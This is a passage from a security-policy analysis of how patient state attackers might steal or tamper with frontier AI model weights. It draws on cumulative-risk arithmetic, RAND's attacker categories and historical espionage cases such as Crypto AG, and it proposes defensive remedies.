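An operation with a 5 per cent chance of success, run twice a year for ten years, has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The table shows how this cumulative chance changes with the chance per attempt and the length of the campaign, assuming two attempts a year.

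| Chance per attempt | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The 5 per cent is an illustration, since RAND's scores do not measure the chance of a complete theft, but it falls well inside RAND's lowest score band, which RAND treats as likely infeasible.

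Repeated attacks also affect how much protection a security level provides. RAND defines level 4 as a system that can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and it thinks leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If one state aims ten a year at a company that stops 99 per cent of them, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 63 per cent, even though the company meets the definition of level 4 the whole time.

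Staff turnover also raises insider risk over time. In Nevo's example, a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees has a 36 per cent chance that none will ever leak. If ten employees leave and are replaced each year, 150 people will have had access after ten years, and the chance that none of them ever leaks is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Either way, counting only current staff understates the exposure to a state that has been recruiting for a decade.

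### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula treats each attempt as independent of the others. Real attempts against one company meet the same defences and often use the same tools, and both sides learn from them.

Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but that figure is too high for attempts on the same company because they face the same defences. A defender who estimates 5 per cent is usually averaging over things it doesn't know about its own security. Suppose that half of all companies are impossible to break into and the other half have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights to each attempt. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts against a randomly chosen company falls to 44 per cent. In the extreme case, one company in twenty has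 a flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and the rest are impossible to break into. Twenty attempts then do no better than one, and the chance stays at 5 per cent. The chance falls because more of the attacker's successes are against companies that have already lost their weights.

The average number of successes is the same in all these cases, since twenty attempts at 5 per cent give one success on average. Shared weaknesses concentrate the successes in fewer companies. With independent attempts, a company that loses its weights at least once loses them about 1.6 times on average over the ten years. In the half-and-half case, the average is about 2.3. This concentration matters a great deal to a state that wants every new model, because the state could steal one after another from a weak company.

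Tools have a similar effect. RAND cites its own earlier study, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and someone else detecting it. An attacker who tries twice a year could use one such flaw in ten attempts. If the software maker fixes it in the third year, none of the later attempts can use it.

Learning can push the error either way. If the attacker learns enough in the first five years to double its chance to 10 per cent, the ten-year total rises to 79 per cent. If the defender improves enough to halve the chance to 2.5 per cent, the total falls to 54 per cent. Only the attacker learns from a failed attempt that nobody notices, and most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years. But defenders also improve in ways unrelated to any particular attacker, such as by fixing old software.

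So 64 per cent is probably too high for a single company whose defences stay as they are. It may be too low for a state that can choose among several developers, since the state needs only one of them to be weak and can use its remaining attempts on another company when the first one's defences hold.

Some attackers can improve their odds by waiting. One expert told RAND that secret and top-secret government networks, which should have no contact with the internet, made about 300 unintended connections a year. An attacker who has already planted malicious code inside such a network can wait for one of these mistakes instead of defeating the network's isolation. Attackers can also take their time planting the code. The people behind the Stuxnet attack reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five suppliers to get a single mechanic with a USB device into the Iranian nuclear site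 at Natanz.

### Operations that lasted decades

The appendix to RAND's 2024 report gives examples of each attack vector, including a few operations that ran for many years. RAND did not assign these operations to its categories. The placements in the table apply RAND's definitions to the resources each state had committed at the start.

| Operation | Length | What the state obtained | Nearest category at the start |
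|---|---|---|---|
| The Cambridge spies, for the Soviet Union | From 1934 until Kim Philby fled to Moscow in 1963 | British diplomatic papers, wartime intelligence and the identities of Western agents | OC3 at most, by labour and money |
| Marcus Klingberg, for the Soviet Union | Up to 26 years, ending with his arrest in 1983 | Israeli research on chemical and biological weapons | OC3, as an insider |
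| Ana Montes, for Cuba | Well over a decade, ending in 2001 | American intelligence on Cuba and the identities of undercover officers | OC3, as an insider |
| Crypto AG, for the United States and West Germany | From a first offer in 1950; ownership from 1970 | Secret messages of more than 100 countries | OC4, by money |

Philby had no access to secrets when Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934. He joined MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, six years later, and by 1944 he was running its work against Soviet spies. (RAND calls him an MI5 executive, but MI5 is the domestic service.) The other members of the group went into the Foreign Office, MI5 and the wartime codebreaking centre. The Soviet recruiters could not have known where each Cambridge graduate would end up, but they only needed some of them to rise to useful positions.

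Cuban intelligence also recruited Montes early, when she held a junior job in the Justice Department. It approached her because she opposed American policy in Central America, and she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency afterwards. An intelligence service can use this method against companies it hasn't thought of yet. Because employers tend to filter candidates by similar criteria, a state can use agents it trained long before it chose the target, as RAND points out. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, but a state could have begun paying for somebody's studies in machine learning years earlier.

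These recruitments took few people and little money. A handler and a few agents, working part-time over several years, use about as much labour as an OC3 operation. Yet RAND's scores give an OC3 operation at most a 20 per cent chance of planting a candidate, and give only states a better chance. The scores are probably right about who can do this, but budgets are a poor way to identify them. The Soviet Union and Cuba differed from a criminal gang mainly in their ability to wait for years without a return. A defender who estimates an attacker's category from its apparent spending would miss such states.

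### Twenty years to buy one company

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes the slow start of the operation against customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG. The company's owner, Boris Hagelin, sold cipher machines to much of the world. In January 1950 the American codebreaker William Friedman proposed paying him $700,000 to sell other countries only machines that the Americans could break. An American committee rejected the proposal because it did not trust Hagelin, and another version failed in June 1951. Hagelin still acted as if he had a deal and kept passing on details of his customers.

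The CIA's plan to buy the company for $2 million failed in 1959, after accountants valued it at less and the NSA withdrew its support. The following year the CIA settled for a licence under which it paid Hagelin to refuse certain sales. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the whole company for about $7 million and hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein and a German trustee. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994.

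Consumer prices in the United States have risen about thirteenfold since 1950 and eightfold since 1970. Friedman's offer would be worth about $9 million today, just within the budget of an OC4 operation. The purchase would cost more than $55 million, which only OC5 covers. The same state was pursuing the same target for the same reason both times, but its category would depend on the year in which it was rated.

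The operation's purpose also changed. At first, the Americans wanted only to keep strong cipher machines away from certain countries. When electronic machines arrived in the 1960s, Hagelin's engineers had little experience with them, so the NSA designed the ciphers and could build in weaknesses that only it knew how to use. According to Crypto Museum, this was an unexpected bonus. Someone rating the operation in 1950 could not have included it, because the technology did not exist yet.

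Swissinfo credits the operation with insight into the Iran hostage crisis, the Falklands War and the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, reports sales to over sixty countries, while SecurityWeek puts the number at about 120. According to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*, the spying allegedly continued until at least 2018, 48 years after the purchase.

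Much of this comes from a leaked history that American intelligence wrote about its own success, with help from German officials, so its judgements deserve some caution. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, accepted the history as authentic in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) but found errors in its account of Switzerland. It also found that Swiss intelligence had known the truth since autumn 1993 and had kept it from the defence ministers of the time.

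These cases show that states sometimes pursue one source for decades, but not how often it works, because spies caught in their first month and companies that refused to sell rarely become famous. The cases also all involve sources that kept producing new secrets for years, which a copied weights file does not do.

### Why one theft may not be worth the wait

A stolen model starts losing value as soon as the thief has it. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. If the gap is similar for other abilities, a thief gets at most about seven months' advantage over anyone who downloads a free model. In the example of twenty attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the state can expect one success in ten years, which would put it ahead of the public models for about seven months out of 120.

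A cap on outgoing data also helps against a patient thief, because a model that takes a year to copy will be behind the public models by the time the copy is complete.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, a stolen model can remain just as dangerous after it has lost its value to a competitor. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years, unless defences against the weapon have improved. Second, the gap may be unusually important, or unusually wide, at a particular moment. If a model can automate AI research, its developer may keep it private. No public model would then follow it within months, and a state that stole it could use it to build better ones. A patient state might save its best access for that moment.

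The falling value of weights therefore mostly gives a state reason to prefer something that lasts. With lasting access to a developer, it could copy each new model as it appeared. Know-how would keep its value longer than any one model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that its loss could "erode technological leads". A state might also alter the models in place instead of copying them.

### Tampering as a long-term aim

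RAND's 2024 scores leave out integrity, which may be their most important omission for a state that plans over decades. Thiergart argued in 2025 that sabotage would remain a threat even if China caught up with American developers, and that other states with strong hacking abilities would have their own reasons to attack. Covert sabotage might work gradually, making a developer's models underperform while the developer wasted computing power on them. She also said nobody knows whether a country sabotaged at the critical time could recover its position.

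Crypto AG is the best historical example, since its owners wanted every customer to keep using the product. They changed it in several ways:

- In the mid-1960s the NSA altered an existing machine, the CX-52, so that it took much longer to repeat itself but moved in a pattern the NSA could predict. The company advertised the new version as more secure, and customers ordered it in quantity.
- The NSA designed electronic circuits whose output looked random to outsiders but which it could break.
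- American officials agreed in 1963 to rewrite the instruction manuals, so that different customers would get a different understanding of secure operation.

The manuals are the closest parallel to the malicious templates that a scan found on Hugging Face. In both cases, an attacker could leave the main component alone and change the instructions that people or programs follow to use it.

Even the owners had trouble keeping control. Crypto Museum reports that when NSA staff visited the factory in August 1970, they found engineers modifying machines for virtually any customer who asked. Most employees did not know who owned the company, so nobody could simply tell them to stop. An early electronic machine, the H-460, was so faulty that the Italian Army returned the first 82 it received, and the improved version did not appear until 1972.

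A hidden change to one AI model's weights may not last, because developers replace their models often and later training may weaken or remove it. A patient saboteur would do better to attack something that carries over from one model to the next, such as the training data, the training code or the tests used to decide which model is good enough to release. This is an inference from how developers work, and there is no public case of a state doing it to a frontier developer.

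Some defences against theft help here. RAND's level 3, for instance, includes frequent checks of each system against a trusted copy of its configuration. The same technique can show that a finished weights file has not changed since its developer approved it. It cannot show that the file was sound when it was approved, and it is of little use during training, when the weights change at every step. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres is meant to protect integrity as well as secrecy, perhaps because the facilities only run finished models on fixed software.

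The Swiss government's experience suggests that customers can also protect themselves by inspecting what they buy. GPDel assumes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that they could check the machines or even influence their design. It concluded that the government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Few customers of an AI developer have similar access, since they usually see only a model's answers. A government that relies on a model could ask to examine how the developer trained it, although nobody yet has a reliable way to find a well-hidden change.

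### Remedies for patient attackers

The simplest fix would add persistence to the categories. A defender would record the number and size of the operations it expects from an attacker, and how long it expects them to continue. Defending against ten OC4 operations a year for ten years is a very different problem from defending against one. RAND has not proposed this change, which is an inference from its warning about repeated attempts. Adding persistence would need no new feasibility scores, unlike adding a separate scale for access. But the defender would have to guess at a foreign state's priorities, which RAND avoided by leaving motive out.

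Even a rough guess would change how a developer spends its money. The developer would count everyone who has ever had access to the weights, not only current staff. It would make permissions expire, vet people again after they join, and periodically rebuild important systems from trusted copies, so that an attacker who got in years ago would have to get in again. RAND's higher levels already contain parts of this, including regular searches for intruders already inside and, at level 4, occasional tests of employees' integrity. Level 4 also calls for vetting investors, because an investor who seemed harmless at first can later use the investment as leverage to get access.

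A cumulative risk budget would cap the total chance of theft over a period and derive from it a limit for each attempt. To keep the ten-year risk below 10 per cent against twenty independent attempts, a developer would have to hold the chance of success for each attempt to about 0.5 per cent. The budget could count only models still ahead of public ones, or those that would remain dangerous after they fell behind. This approach is also an inference, borrowed from fields such as reactor safety, where engineers estimate how often accidents occur per year of operation. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike accidents, seek out the weakest target.

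The larger problem is proving that a plan is adequate. A developer would have to see about 600 independent test attacks fail in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success is below 0.5 per cent. AI agents could perhaps run that many attacks on software, but no company could test its defences against insiders by planting 600 false employees. A budget would therefore be more useful for comparing plans than for certifying that one is adequate.

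If the government set a design-basis threat and revised it at fixed intervals, the guess would be better informed, because intelligence agencies know more than companies do about what foreign states want. A separate RAND study draws lessons for AI security from the rules for nuclear, chemical and health-care sites. It concludes that a working system needs capable leadership, security requirements, checks on compliance and means of enforcement. Using a design-basis threat against patient attackers goes beyond that conclusion and is an inference from nuclear practice.

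The US nuclear version already assumes knowledgeable help from inside. A version for AI developers could require them to assume that at least one person with access to the weights was already working for a foreign state when hired. Testers could simulate this by placing one of their own in an ordinary job at the company a year before the exercise. This would be slow and awkward, but it would test the company against an attacker who waits, which a two-week exercise cannot do. The AI version would have to be revised much faster than the nuclear one, whose last major change took almost four years. Each revision should also account for what attackers may have planted while the previous version was in force.

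Deterrence has the most published support, from the Defense Science Board in 2013 and the AI security agenda in 2026. It reduces the number of attempts, not the chance that each succeeds, and the two matter about equally. In the example, cutting twenty attempts to ten lowers the chance of at least one success in ten years from 64 to 40 per cent, and so does halving the chance per attempt. A company can lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, but only governments can do much about the number of attempts.

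Deterrence is weakest against operations that require patience, because a state cannot threaten an attacker it has not identified, and a planted employee or a quiet investor is hard to identify as an attacker. The Soviet Union ran Philby as an agent for 29 years, and for about half of that time it faced a nuclear-armed Western alliance. Crypto AG's customers had no one to threaten because, until the end, they thought they were dealing with a Swiss manufacturer.
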